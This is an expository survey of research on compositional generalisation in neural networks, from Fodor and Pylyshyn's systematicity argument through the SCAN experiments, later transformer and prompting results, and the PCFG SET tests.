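# Compositional generalisation failures of neural language models on relational reasoning: the evidence from SCAN, CLEVR-style and other synthetic tasks

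## What compositional generalisation is and how a test isolates it

Compositional generalisation means correctly handling new combinations of familiar parts. A person who learns a new verb, say "to dax", can immediately follow the instruction "dax twice", because "twice" works on "dax" as it does on any other verb. Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, opened with this example and tested whether neural networks generalise the same way. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of the connections between many simple units. Researchers have since run similar tests on far larger language models to find out whether a model has learned a general rule or a shortcut, which is a pattern that gives right answers on examples like those in training but isn't the rule that defines the task.

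Much of the evidence comes from artificial tasks. In SCAN a model translates commands into actions, in CLEVR it answers questions about pictures of simple objects, and in CLUTRR it works out how two people in a short story are related.

### The basic terms

The term comes from the principle of compositionality, which holds that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and on how they combine. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) point out in *Compositionality decomposed* that the principle alone rules out very little, because it allows even a system that treats every sentence as a single indivisible part with its own meaning. They therefore break the idea down into separate behavioural tests, two of which recur throughout the literature.

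Systematicity means recombining known parts without increasing length or depth. *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2024) gives the example of someone who has learned "red" and "car" separately and should then understand "red car". Productivity means applying known rules to inputs longer or deeper than any in training. A child who can follow "the cat that ate the rat" can usually follow "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat".

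Relational composition means inferring a relation between two things from relations that link each of them to a third. As a rule:

r(X, Z) holds if s(X, Y) and t(Y, Z) hold.

Let s and t both be "father of" and r be "grandfather of". If Abe is the father of Ben and Ben is the father of Cal, then Abe is the grandfather of Cal. The relations s and t can also differ. For example, the brother of someone's mother is that person's uncle. The conclusion of one step, called a hop, can serve as a premise of the next, so a chain of any length yields an answer.

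The rule works only if each relation keeps its meaning from one premise to the next. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn give the example that turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This follows only because "slower than" is the same relation in both premises. Two similar relations would not be enough. "Furrier than" is also transitive, but "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are furrier than Ferraris" do not imply that turtles are slower than Ferraris.

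### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The turtle example is part of a larger argument that Fodor and Pylyshyn made in 1988 about what kind of machine the mind is. In the view they call Classical, thinking resembles the work of a digital computer that builds and rewrites strings of symbols. They argue against connectionists, who hold that the mind is a neural network and needs no such symbols.

1. Thought is systematic. Nobody can think that John loves the girl and yet be unable to think that the girl loves John. A phrase book is different: a traveller can memorise the foreign sentence for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and have no idea how to put Uncle Arthur's cat on Granny's mat.
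2. This is no accident. A theory of the mind has to explain why there are no "punctate" minds, whose abilities consist of a handful of unrelated thoughts.
3. Classical architecture explains it. The representations of the two thoughts contain the same parts (John, loves, the girl), and mental processes operate on the way the parts fit together. A system that can build one of the thoughts has everything it needs to build the other.
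4. Connectionist architecture does not explain it. The nodes of a network have no meaningful parts and stand only in causal relations to each other. A network can have a node for "a bears R to b" and none for "b bears R to a".
5. So the mind, at the level where its states represent things, is not a connectionist network. A network may still be the hardware on which a Classical system runs.

An older argument, from productivity, holds that people can in principle understand endlessly many sentences, so they must build them from parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this argument sound but did not rely on it, because their opponents denied that human ability is unbounded. Hardly anyone, for example, can make sense of "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn instead argued from systematicity, which let them reach the same conclusion from a weaker premise.

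The argument concerns what an architecture guarantees. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that someone could build only networks that have the second node whenever they have the first, but they object that nothing in connectionism requires this. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, stress that nobody in the 1980s debate was asking whether a network can behave systematically. They imagine a language with only four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind could store these as a list and never make a mistake, but the list would not explain why every speaker has all four. A network with a perfect test score therefore does not refute Fodor and Pylyshyn, and one that fails shows that gaps are possible, which they would have expected.

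The main connectionist reply is that networks can represent structure without a separate node for every thought. Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, described a way to do it. Every filler (John, the girl) is a list of numbers, or vector, and so is every role (the one who loves, the one who is loved). The network binds a filler to its role with a tensor product, written ⊗, which multiplies each number in one vector by each number in the other, and then it adds up the results:

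John ⊗ lover + girl ⊗ loved

If John and the girl swap roles, the total changes. A simple calculation also recovers who fills which role, provided the role vectors are independent of each other.

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, argued that Fodor and Pylyshyn had wrongly generalised from networks in which each concept has one fixed node. In such a network, activating "John", "loves" and "girl" produces the same pattern whoever does the loving. If representations are spread over many units, the pattern for John can vary with his role, so the network can distinguish the two cases. Chalmers also objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument proves too much, because it makes no exception for networks that implement a Classical machine. Taken literally, it rules out these networks too, though everyone agrees that they are possible. Chalmers conceded, however, that distributed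 representations allow compositional structure but do not guarantee it.

It is disputed whether Classical architecture does any better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* reports the objection that a programmer can also write symbolic rules that accept "John loves Mary" and reject "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that such rules need an extra restriction, which someone would have to justify, whereas the systematic version is the simpler default. Fodor and Pylyshyn seem to have been right on the narrow point that a network's architecture alone does not guarantee systematicity, and Smolensky largely granted this. Experiments are needed to determine whether a network can acquire systematicity through training.

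### How the models learn

A training set is a collection of inputs with their correct outputs. After each example or small batch of examples, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights slightly to bring its output closer to the correct one. A test set contains examples not used in training. The division between the two sets is called the split. Test examples are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training examples, and out-of-distribution if they differ from them in a way the experimenter controls.

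A recurrent network reads a sequence one word at a time and, at each step, updates a vector that summarises what it has read so far. Translation tasks usually use two such networks. An encoder condenses the input into a vector, and a decoder produces the output from that vector one item at a time. The weakness of this design is that a single vector has to hold all the information about the input.

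Attention reduces a network's reliance on a running summary of the input. At each step, the network computes how relevant each input position is and weights the information from that position accordingly. The transformer, introduced in 2017, drops the running summary and processes all positions in parallel through layers of attention. Today's large language models are based on it.

Pretraining is a long first round of training on a huge body of general text, typically to predict the next word. Fine-tuning continues training from the resulting weights on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. Some experimenters skip both and train a small network from scratch on the artificial task alone, which lets them know every example it was trained on.

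A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. Reasoning models are language models trained, usually by rewarding correct answers, to write long chains of thought. This can change relational composition tasks considerably, because a model that has written "Abe is Cal's grandfather" can use that sentence as a premise instead of working out the whole chain of relations internally.

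### Twenty commands and three learners

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a way to tell from behaviour whether a learner has a rule. In his example, which Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) retell in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, a toy language has ten names and ten predicates, and hence 100 sentences. One speaker knows the 20 words and how to join them, and another has memorised 100 separate facts, one for each sentence. The two behave identically on those 100 sentences. To distinguish them, Evans proposed introducing a new name in a single sentence and checking whether the speaker understands it with the other predicates.

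A compositional split tests compositional generalisation by keeping chosen combinations out of training. For example, four verbs ("walk", "clap", "wave" and "jump") and five modifiers make 20 modified commands. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat the action, "left" and "right" put a turn before it, and "back" puts two left turns before it. The correct output for "jump twice" is JUMP JUMP, and for "jump left" it is LTURN JUMP. The training set contains each verb on its own and the 15 modified commands for "walk", "clap" and "wave". The test set contains the five modified commands for "jump".

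A rule learner has worked out what each verb and modifier contributes to the output. A memoriser stores whole commands with their outputs. A similarity learner treats two verbs as interchangeable once it has seen both with at least two of the same modifiers. It can then answer a new command by swapping one verb's action for the other's in a stored answer. If it can't do that, it gives the answer stored with the closest command of the same length.

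For comparison, the experimenter also tries a random split, again keeping all the single verbs in training. Suppose this split removes "walk twice", "walk back", "clap left", "wave thrice" and "jump right" from training. Every verb still occurs there with several modifiers.

| Learner | Random split | "Jump" commands withheld | Output for "jump twice" when withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | JUMP JUMP |
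| Memoriser | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | none |
| Similarity learner | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | WALK WALK |

Only the memoriser fails on the random split. The compositional split separates the rule learner from the similarity learner, which has never seen "jump" with a modifier and so has no basis for treating it like "walk".

The errors deserve as much attention as the scores. The memoriser produces no output for a new command. The similarity learner gets the modifier right and the verb wrong, so giving partial credit would overstate its ability. Across the five test commands, it produces 4 of the 12 required actions in the right place. A rule learner that had misread "thrice" would fail on every command containing that word, whatever the verb, and on no others.

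The result also depends on coverage, the share and variety of possible combinations that appear in training. If "jump twice" and "jump left" are moved into the training set, the similarity learner gets the remaining three commands right and scores the same as the rule learner, though its method has not changed.

*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) grades tests by how far they depart from training, using levels that Hadley defined in 1994. Weak systematicity covers new combinations in which every word appears in a position it occupied in training. Quasi-systematicity extends this to embedded clauses. Strong systematicity requires a model to handle a word in a position where it never appeared in training. The random split above requires only weak systematicity. The split that withholds "jump" is meant to test strong systematicity,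 though without embedded clauses.

Some rules in relational reasoning are facts about English vocabulary, such as that a mother's brother is an uncle. If an experimenter withheld such a rule entirely, the test would measure whether the model can guess a word. A fairer design teaches each two-step rule and then withholds particular people, particular sequences of rules or longer chains.

### Generated data and misleading scores

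Nearly all these tests use data that a program generates from a small grammar or set of rules. The experimenter decides exactly which combinations go into training, the rules supply the correct answer to every item, and the program can produce new items with no extra work. Lake and Baroni note that most sentences in a large body of ordinary text also occur only once, but such text is unsuitable because nobody controls how those sentences are new. Generated data is less realistic, however, and Sinha and colleagues warn that it may miss the variety and complexity of real problems.

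Even when a test controls which combinations appear in training, several things can push a model's score below its capability. A network trained only on short outputs may stop too early on a long one, even if it has learned the parts. When Lake and Baroni supplied the correct output length, accuracy rose, but many errors remained. Unfamiliar wording can also lower the score. Hupkes and colleagues test this separately by replacing words with synonyms and checking whether the output changes. Vegner and colleagues add that one component of a system may represent a combination properly while a later component causes a wrong answer. They compare this to a child who understands that hidden objects still exist but fails a test of it because the child is distracted or bored.

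Scores can also be too high, usually because the training and test data overlap. In Lake and Baroni's random split, for example, one test command was new as a whole, but each of its two halves occurred 83 times in training. Having few possible answers also raises scores, since a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will be right about half the time. The task may also have a solution that the designer did not foresee. Vegner and colleagues describe experiments in which animals had to match pairs of items by whether the two were the same or different. Some of the animals were responding to how much variety a set contained, which did not require comparing the items.

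Overlap between training and test data is hard to measure for pretrained models, because the training text is too large to inspect fully and companies rarely publish it. Researchers can write new test items with invented names after a model's training has ended, so that the model cannot have seen those exact items. It may still have seen the same pattern many times with other names.

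## SCAN: translating commands into actions

SCAN consists of 20,910 short commands in simplified English, each paired with the one sequence of actions that carries it out. Lake and Baroni released it with their 2018 experiments on recurrent networks, and researchers still use it. The name is short for a simplified version of the CommAI Navigation tasks, an earlier set of exercises for artificial agents.

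### Thirteen words and six actions

The verbs are "walk", "look", "run", "jump" and "turn". Only "turn" always needs a direction. The other eight words are "left", "right", "opposite", "around", "twice", "thrice", "and" and "after". The six output actions are WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, LTURN and RTURN.

The size of the dataset follows from its grammar. Each of the four ordinary verbs can stand alone or take one of six direction phrases ("left", "opposite left", "around left" and the same three with "right"), which makes 28 phrases. "Turn" takes the same six directions, for a total of 34. Any phrase can stand as it is or end in "twice" or "thrice", so there are 102 possible clauses. A command is either one clause or two clauses joined by "and" or "after":

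102 + 2 × 102 × 102 = 20,910

Fixed rules turn each command into actions. Take "walk twice after jump around left":

1. "After" divides the command into two clauses, "walk twice" and "jump around left". "Twice" applies only within its own clause.
2. "Walk" becomes WALK, so "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK.
3. "Jump left" would be LTURN JUMP. "Around" repeats that pair four times, so the agent jumps at each quarter of a full circle: LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP.
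4. "After" puts the actions of the second clause first. The output is LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP WALK WALK.

Replacing "after" with "and" would put the two WALKs first. Replacing "around" with "opposite" would make the agent turn left twice and then jump once. An answer is correct only if every action matches, so one wrong turn in a sequence of 40 actions makes it wrong.

### The 2018 experiments

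Lake and Baroni trained three kinds of recurrent encoder-decoder network: simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs. The last two are "gated", meaning that they learn what to keep and what to discard from earlier steps. They varied the size of the networks and tried each kind with and without attention, which gave 180 designs, and trained each design five times from different random weights. The best scores below are five-run averages for whichever design did best on each test, so they slightly overstate the networks' performance. The best design overall was a two-layer LSTM with 200 units per layer and no attention.

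In the first experiment, the networks trained on a random 80% of the commands. The best network translated 99.8% of the remaining commands correctly. Lake and Baroni then retrained the best overall design on much smaller shares of the dataset. It scored about 5% after training on 1% of the commands, 54% after 2% and 93% after 4%.

The grammar explains how the networks can learn from so few commands. Two per cent of the dataset is about 420 commands, nearly all with two clauses. Together they contain more than 800 clauses, and since only 102 different clauses exist, each appears about eight times. A typical test command is therefore a new pairing of two clauses that the network has already seen whole. Vegner and colleagues suspect for this reason that the random split tests only weak systematicity. But seeing the clauses a few times was not enough. With 1% of the commands in training, almost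 every clause still appeared, about four times on average, and accuracy was only 5%.

The second experiment tested productivity. The training set held all 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions, and the test set held the other 3,920, which need between 24 and 48. The best network on this test, a small GRU with attention, scored 20.8%. The design that did best across all the experiments scored 13.8%. Nearly all of its correct answers were among the shortest outputs in the test, and its accuracy dropped sharply between 25 and 26 actions. It also succeeded only on commands of eight or nine words. In training, outputs of 20 or more actions always came from commands of that length, whereas "jump around left thrice" needs 24 actions and has only four words. The network seems to have learned that long outputs go with long commands, which is true of the training set but not of SCAN as a whole.

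When Lake and Baroni supplied the correct output length, the best network's accuracy rose to 60.2%, while the best overall design reached only 23.6%. Even 60.2% overstates the network's ability, because the length reveals part of the answer. "Jump around left twice" and "jump around left thrice" differ only in how long the same pattern continues, so a network that knows the length does not have to understand "thrice". On commands requiring 48 actions, the best network still got only 22.8% right.

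In the third experiment, Lake and Baroni withheld "jump" as in the 20-command example, but on the full dataset. The one-word command "jump" made up about a tenth of the training. A second version did the same with "turn left". The best score was 90.3% for "turn left" and 1.2% for "jump".

The commands "turn left" and "jump" differ in how their actions appear in the training outputs. LTURN appears throughout the training set even when "turn left" does not, because "walk left" becomes LTURN WALK and "run around left" contains four LTURNs. The decoder is therefore often trained to produce LTURN in the middle of a sequence. JUMP occurs in training only as the complete answer to the one-word command "jump", so a network that learns which actions tend to follow which has no examples of JUMP next to another action.

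The errors suggest that even the success with "turn left" did not come from a rule. In a typical run, the best overall design made 45 errors on the "turn left" test, all on two-clause commands in which one clause was plain "turn left" or "turn left thrice". The network could translate "turn left" alone and "jump right and turn left twice", yet it failed on "jump right and turn left", which a person who understood the longer command would be unlikely to get wrong. If the network had misunderstood "and", it would have failed on many other commands too.

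The network failed almost completely with "jump". In a typical run, it got only two of the longer commands right, "jump and run opposite right" and "jump and walk around left thrice". The correct answers to both begin with the bare action JUMP, as the training answer did.

Lake and Baroni also compared the encoder's vectors for different commands using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The nearest neighbours of "run" were "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), as expected for three verbs that behave alike. The nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at 0.15. "Run twice" was close to "look twice" (0.72), while "jump twice" had no close neighbour. The network had grouped verbs that occurred in the same combinations, and "jump" occurred in none, so nothing the network had learned about "run" carried over to it.

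The networks may have failed on longer "jump" commands because they had too little evidence, not because they lacked rules. To test this, Lake and Baroni added a few of these commands to the training set. Accuracy on the rest was 38.3% with 8 added commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A learner that used rules should need only one or two examples to see that "jump" is a verb like the others, and should then get every command right. The networks improved gradually, as if they were learning case by case.

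### Recombining familiar words

The "jump" test mixes two problems. A network has to work out what sort of word "jump" is from a single one-word command, and then combine it with other words. Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, suggested that the failure may have come more from the first problem than the second. They designed new splits in which every word is thoroughly familiar and only the combination is new.

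In the easiest of these, the test set holds every command that contains "jump around right", while training includes many examples of "walk around right" and "jump around left". The network scored 98.4%. In the hardest, "around left" and plain "right" are common in training, but no ordinary verb appears with "around right". The same network scored 2.5%, even though SCAN treats left and right as mirror images throughout, so a model that had learned the symmetry could translate the held-out commands.

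Long outputs explain part of this result. When Loula and colleagues instead withheld "opposite right", which needs fewer actions than "around right", accuracy was 47.6%, with large differences between runs. But length can't be the whole explanation. In another split, the network was trained on "run opposite right" and "jump around right" but not on "run right" or "jump right". The withheld commands were shorter than the ones in training, yet accuracy was only 23.5%.

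Loula and colleagues then tested how much evidence the network needed to learn "around right". Training on the phrase with a single verb, as in "look around right", was enough for nearly perfect scores on "jump around right". But one verb contributes about 1,100 commands. With 64 of them the network reached about 70%, and accuracy did not peak until 512. The network resembled the similarity learner in the 20-command example, because it could readily swap one verb for another in a phrase it knew but could not work out the phrase from "around" and "right".

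### Whether SCAN rewards simple models

A different objection is that a model may need to do very little to score well on SCAN. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, pointed out that a decoder hardly ever needs to remember what it has already produced, because it can translate each phrase of the command in turn and count repetitions. In a realistic task such as translation into French, by contrast, each word depends on the words already chosen.

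Bastings and colleagues tested the idea by removing the connection that feeds the decoder its previous action. Without it, the networks still scored 100% on the random split. On the split that withheld "turn left", the GRU scored 90.8% without the connection and 59.1% with it. The researchers had predicted this improvement, since a decoder that doesn't receive its previous outputs can't learn accidental patterns in which action follows which.

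They also built a harder dataset, NACS (SCAN spelled backwards), in which the input is a sequence of actions and the network has to find a command that produces it. Several commands can be correct, and the scoring accepts any that translates back into the given actions. For example, WALK JUMP can come from "walk and jump" or "jump after walk", so the decoder's choice between "and" and "after" must depend on which verb it has already produced.

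On the random split of NACS, the damaged GRU scored 51.2% and the intact one 99.8%. With "turn left" withheld, they scored 16.9% and 55.9% respectively. No network scored above 0.3% with "jump" withheld. Adding 32 "jump" commands to the training set raised the intact GRU's score to only 42.0%, compared with 99.6% on SCAN.

The objection weakens the successes on SCAN more than the failures. A network can pass the random split by a simple method that would be useless elsewhere, but that method did not work for the damaged GRU on the length split (17.8%) or on withheld "jump" (0.7%).

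The study also improved accuracy on some of the tests that networks had failed in 2018. Bastings and colleagues trained in small batches and stopped when accuracy on examples set aside from the training data stopped rising. Their intact GRU scored 12.5% on withheld "jump", ten times the earlier best, and 88.0% with eight added commands, compared with Lake and Baroni's 38.3%. Accuracy also rose in a small translation experiment. Lake and Baroni had taught a network that "I am daxy" is "je suis daxiste" in French, and it then correctly translated only one of eight new sentences with "daxy". The GRU of Bastings and colleagues got 70.8% right.

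### Separating syntax from meaning

If networks fail on "jump" because they tie each word too closely to the words around it, a different design might help. Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, built a recurrent network that processes each command in two streams. One turns each word into a vector without any information about its neighbours. The other uses the surrounding words to determine which input word to attend to at each step of the output. This second stream can only direct attention, and the network produces the action from the first stream's vectors.

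For "jump twice", the second stream only has to point at the first word two times, as it would for "walk twice". The first stream supplies JUMP, which it already learned from the one-word command. Russin and colleagues compare this arrangement to a symbolic program, which also stores a variable's value separately from the operations on it, though the network has no built-in SCAN rules.

On withheld "jump", the network's median score over 25 runs was 91.0%. The mean was lower, at 78.4%, because most runs were nearly perfect but some failed badly, even though they differed only in their random starting weights. Letting information about neighbouring words leak into the first stream reduced the mean to 42.3%, which is good evidence that the high scores depended on the separation.

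Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about what an architecture guarantees. This network comes closer to a guarantee than an ordinary one does, but its failed runs show that it doesn't provide one. Attending to the right word also does not determine how many times to attend to it, and the gain did not extend to the length split, where the network scored 15.2%, no better than its predecessors.

### Training settings that hid an ability

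By 2021 most researchers had moved from recurrent networks to transformers, which seemed to fail in the same way. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) argued that much of the failure came from settings that experimenters had copied from machine translation without checking them.

One of these settings was how a transformer represents word order. Since it processes all positions in parallel, it needs a separate signal for each item's position. The usual signal was the item's absolute position (first, second, third). A transformer trained on outputs of up to 22 actions gets no training on position 23 and learns to stop by then. Csordás and colleagues instead used relative positions, which encode the distance between two items. They also tried a Universal Transformer, which applies the same weights in every layer, so an operation learned in one layer is available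 in all of them.

On the standard length split, relative positions raised accuracy from zero to 20%. When training instead included outputs of up to 26 actions, the Universal Transformer with relative positions scored 100% on longer outputs, while the same network with absolute positions scored 21%.

Such a large effect from four extra actions has an explanation in the grammar. An ordinary verb with "around" and "thrice" needs 3 × 8 = 24 actions. With a cutoff of 22, no such clause can appear in training at all. There are eight of them (four verbs and two directions), and the commands that contain at least one number

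8 + 2 × (102² − 94²) = 3,144

or 80% of the 3,920 test commands. Csordás and colleagues give the same share for combinations missing from training. The standard length split is therefore largely a test of systematicity as well. It asks for longer outputs, and in four cases out of five it also asks for a combination of modifiers that no ordinary verb has shown. The 20% that the improved transformers scored is just the share of the test that lacks this second difficulty. The match does not prove that they solved exactly those commands, but it fits the researchers' own view that relative positions largely dealt with the stopping problem and left the problem of new combinations. A cutoff of 26 lets about 700 commands with the missing clauses into training.

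Another setting was when to stop training. Experimenters commonly stop once a network no longer improves on set-aside examples that resemble the training data. On these datasets, accuracy on such examples soon reaches 100%, while accuracy on new combinations may still be rising. The clearest case is COGS, a larger artificial language, on which the published transformer score for new combinations was 35%. When Csordás and colleagues ran the original program without early stopping, the score rose to 65%, and further changes brought their own model to 81%. The networks' scores on ordinary test data were indistinguishable.

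A failing score can thus reflect the training setup rather than what the network can learn, so a single failed configuration is poor evidence about a whole architecture. The improved scores also call for some caution, because SCAN has no separate set of new combinations for choosing settings. For COGS, Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that they had to look at performance on the generalisation test itself. Such results show that a good configuration exists, but they are weaker evidence that an experimenter would find it without seeing the test results.

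### Least-to-most prompting

Systems that combined a neural network with symbolic components had reached 100% on SCAN by 2020, but they relied on mechanisms designed for such tasks. In 2022 a general language model solved the length split without any training on SCAN. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues reported this result in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, where they put a few worked examples into the prompt of code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family.

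The method first prompts the model with 8 examples of breaking a command into smaller ones, then with 14 examples of translating commands into actions. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) illustrates the procedure with "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model splits this command into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It then translates "look right", and the experiment's program adds this answer to the prompt before asking the model to translate "look around right". Each new problem is therefore only one step harder than one the model has just solved.

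Least-to-most prompting scored 99.7% on the length split, compared with 16.7% for an ordinary prompt with examples and 16.2% for a chain-of-thought prompt. It scored lower with two other OpenAI models of the time, reaching 76.0% with text-davinci-002 and 60.7% with code-davinci-001.

To save space, the prompts used Python notation as a shorthand, in which "look twice" becomes "LOOK" * 2. A small script later wrote out the repetitions, so the model did not have to produce 48 actions in a row, as earlier networks had failed to do. The shorthand can't account for the result by itself, because the chain-of-thought prompt used the same shorthand and the same 14 translation examples, and lacked only the decomposition. Zhou and colleagues also found that the model itself could learn to expand the shorthand with 99.7% accuracy.

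The 13 remaining errors look quite unlike those of the 2018 networks. They are slips in applying a rule, of the kind a careless person might make. In six, the model misapplied "twice" or "thrice" after "around". In one of these, it correctly translated "run around right" as four repetitions of a turn and a run, but then wrote nine repetitions for "thrice" instead of twelve. In the other seven errors, it treated "after" as "and", so the clauses came out in the wrong order.

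It's less clear how much of the rules the model worked out for itself. Zhou and colleagues intended the 14 examples to cover the meaning of every kind of SCAN command, and people also wrote the eight examples of how to break a command into parts. Eight are enough because SCAN's grammar has only about 20 rules. The experiment shows that a language model can take rules illustrated by a few short examples and apply them to much longer commands. It does not test whether the model would infer the rules from thousands of unexplained pairs of commands and actions, as models had to in 2018.

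### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have tested much larger networks on the original task. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, fine-tuned two openly available language models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They first trained the models to imitate the correct outputs, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces eight answers to a command and training makes the better ones more likely. One version rewarded only fully correct answers, while another gave partial credit for the right actions and the right pattern. By contrast, Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025), in *Can Constructions “SCAN” Compositionality?*, trained a small transformer from scratch. Before training, their program found recurring templates in the commands and replaced the words that vary with numbered slots.

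The table gives accuracy in per cent. A dash marks a split for which the study gives no comparable score.

| Model | Length | "Turn left" withheld | "Jump" withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best recurrent networks (Lake and Baroni) | 20.8 | 90.3 | 1.2 |
| Separate streams (Russin and colleagues) | 15.2 | 99.9 | 91.0 (median) |
| Transformer with relative positions (Csordás and colleagues) | 20 | – | – |
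| Code-davinci-002, least-to-most (Zhou and colleagues) | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Small transformer with templates (Katrapati and Shrivastava) | – | – | 47.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation only (Fu and Liu) | 11.9 | 69.0 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, partial-credit rewards (Fu and Liu) | 23.4 | 70.7 | – |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, imitation only (Fu and Liu) | 18.4 | 78.1 | – |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, partial-credit rewards (Fu and Liu) | 21.8 | 78.8 | – |

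On the length split, fine-tuned language models with billions of weights did about as well as a single-layer GRU with 50 units. On the split that withholds "turn left", they did worse than the best networks of 2018. Pretraining on a huge amount of text evidently does not prevent a model from learning narrow patterns during fine-tuning on SCAN.

Many of the answers that failed strict scoring were close to correct. After reinforcement learning with partial credit, Llama's outputs on the length split matched the correct pattern at 92% of positions on average, but only 23% were correct throughout. Reinforcement learning also seems to have changed which answer the model ranked first more than which answers it could find. When Fu and Liu sampled ten answers per command and counted the command as solved if any was correct, the model trained only by imitation solved 23.8%, and the two reinforcement-learning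 versions solved 23.8% and 24.4%.

Prompting without fine-tuning gives higher but still imperfect scores. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) gave several language models examples in the prompt and compared direct answers with three methods of written reasoning. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, stayed below 85% on SCAN with all four methods, and an ordinary chain of thought did not improve on its direct answers. On MiniSCAN, a smaller related dataset, it stayed below 36%, and a chain of thought lowered its score. Together with the results of Zhou and colleagues, this suggests that writing out steps helps only when the steps are the right ones.

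None of these models is among the strongest of 2026, and a perfect score from one of the strongest would be hard to interpret. The complete dataset has been on GitHub since Lake and Baroni released it, and their paper prints the entire grammar and translation rules. A model trained on text from the internet may have read the rules, the answers or both. Results from physics illustrate how much such exposure can matter. According to *Line Goes Up?* (2025), GPT-4 answered 65% of a benchmark's fixed, public physics questions correctly but only 26% of its changing ones, though some of that gap could come from a difference in difficulty.

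Exposure to SCAN is unlikely to explain by itself the 99.7% accuracy that Zhou and colleagues report. If code-davinci-002 had memorised the answers, it should have produced them with the other two prompts too, but with those it scored below 17%.

A pretrained model has a further advantage even if it has never encountered SCAN. It has already learned from ordinary English that "jump" is a verb like "walk" and that people can do it twice. The split that withholds "jump" was meant to keep this information from the learner. A high score from such a model is therefore weak evidence that it can work out the use of a new word from one example. A low score is easier to interpret, because leaked answers and prior exposure to English should both raise scores, though poor training settings can still be the cause.

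A method that does well on one split may also do poorly on another. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) discusses GECA, which creates extra training examples by recombining pieces of existing ones. GECA scored 82% with "jump" or "around right" withheld, but less than 52% on newer SCAN splits where the combinations in training and test differ as much as possible.

Some researchers now use SCAN mainly to check their experimental setup. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) uses the split that withholds a verb to confirm that its networks reproduce an earlier result in meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it learns how to learn. The experiments on the paper's own questions use separate artificial grammars.

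## PCFG SET, CFQ and COGS: larger artificial languages

A SCAN command has at most two clauses, and its few modifiers combine in only a handful of ways. Researchers therefore built larger artificial languages in 2019 and 2020. In PCFG SET, operations can nest to any depth. CFQ contains questions about how people, films and companies are related, and COGS contains English sentences with subordinate clauses.

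### PCFG SET and five meanings of "compositional"

PCFG SET is an exercise in editing strings of letters. Hupkes and colleagues built it from ten operations. "Swap" exchanges the first and last letters of a string, "repeat" writes the string twice, "echo" repeats its last letter, and "append" joins two strings. Take the input "append swap F G H , repeat I J":

1. "Swap F G H" gives H G F.
2. "Repeat I J" gives I J I J.
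3. "Append" joins the two results: H G F I J I J.

The dataset has about 100,000 such inputs, whose lengths and nesting depths match those of English sentences in a translation corpus. The alphabet has 520 symbols and no string appears twice as a starting argument, so memorising strings helps little.

Hupkes and colleagues used the task to test five properties separately. Besides systematicity and productivity, they tested three others:

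- Substitutivity means that replacing a part with a synonym leaves the meaning of the whole unchanged.
- Localism means that the meaning of an expression depends only on the meanings of its immediate parts, however those parts came about. In arithmetic, 14 − (2 + 3) has the same value as 14 − 5.
- Overgeneralisation means applying a rule to an exception, as a child does who says "goed" for "went". Hupkes and colleagues treat it as a sign that the learner has a rule.

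They trained an LSTM with attention, a transformer, and a convolutional network, which builds up its representation from small groups of neighbouring symbols. The scores are percentages. For substitutivity and localism, the scores show how often two answers from the same network agreed, whether or not they were correct.

| Test | What the network faces | LSTM | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
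| Ordinary test | New inputs of the same kind | 79 | 85 | 92 |
| Systematicity | Pairs of operations never combined in training | 53 | 56 | 72 |
| Productivity | At least nine operations, after at most eight in training | 30 | 31 | 50 |
| Substitutivity, common synonym | A second name for an operation, as frequent as the first | 80 | 95 | 98 |
| Substitutivity, rare synonym | A second name that appears only in one-operation inputs | 60 | 58 | 90 |
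| Localism | The same input whole and worked out step by step | 46 | 59 | 54 |
| Overgeneralisation | Exceptions to the rules, at the peak during training | 68 | 79 | 88 |

The transformer did best on everything except localism, where the convolutional network came first, as its local way of combining symbols would suggest. But Hupkes and colleagues did not tune the networks' settings, and they warn against reading the scores as general facts about the three architectures.

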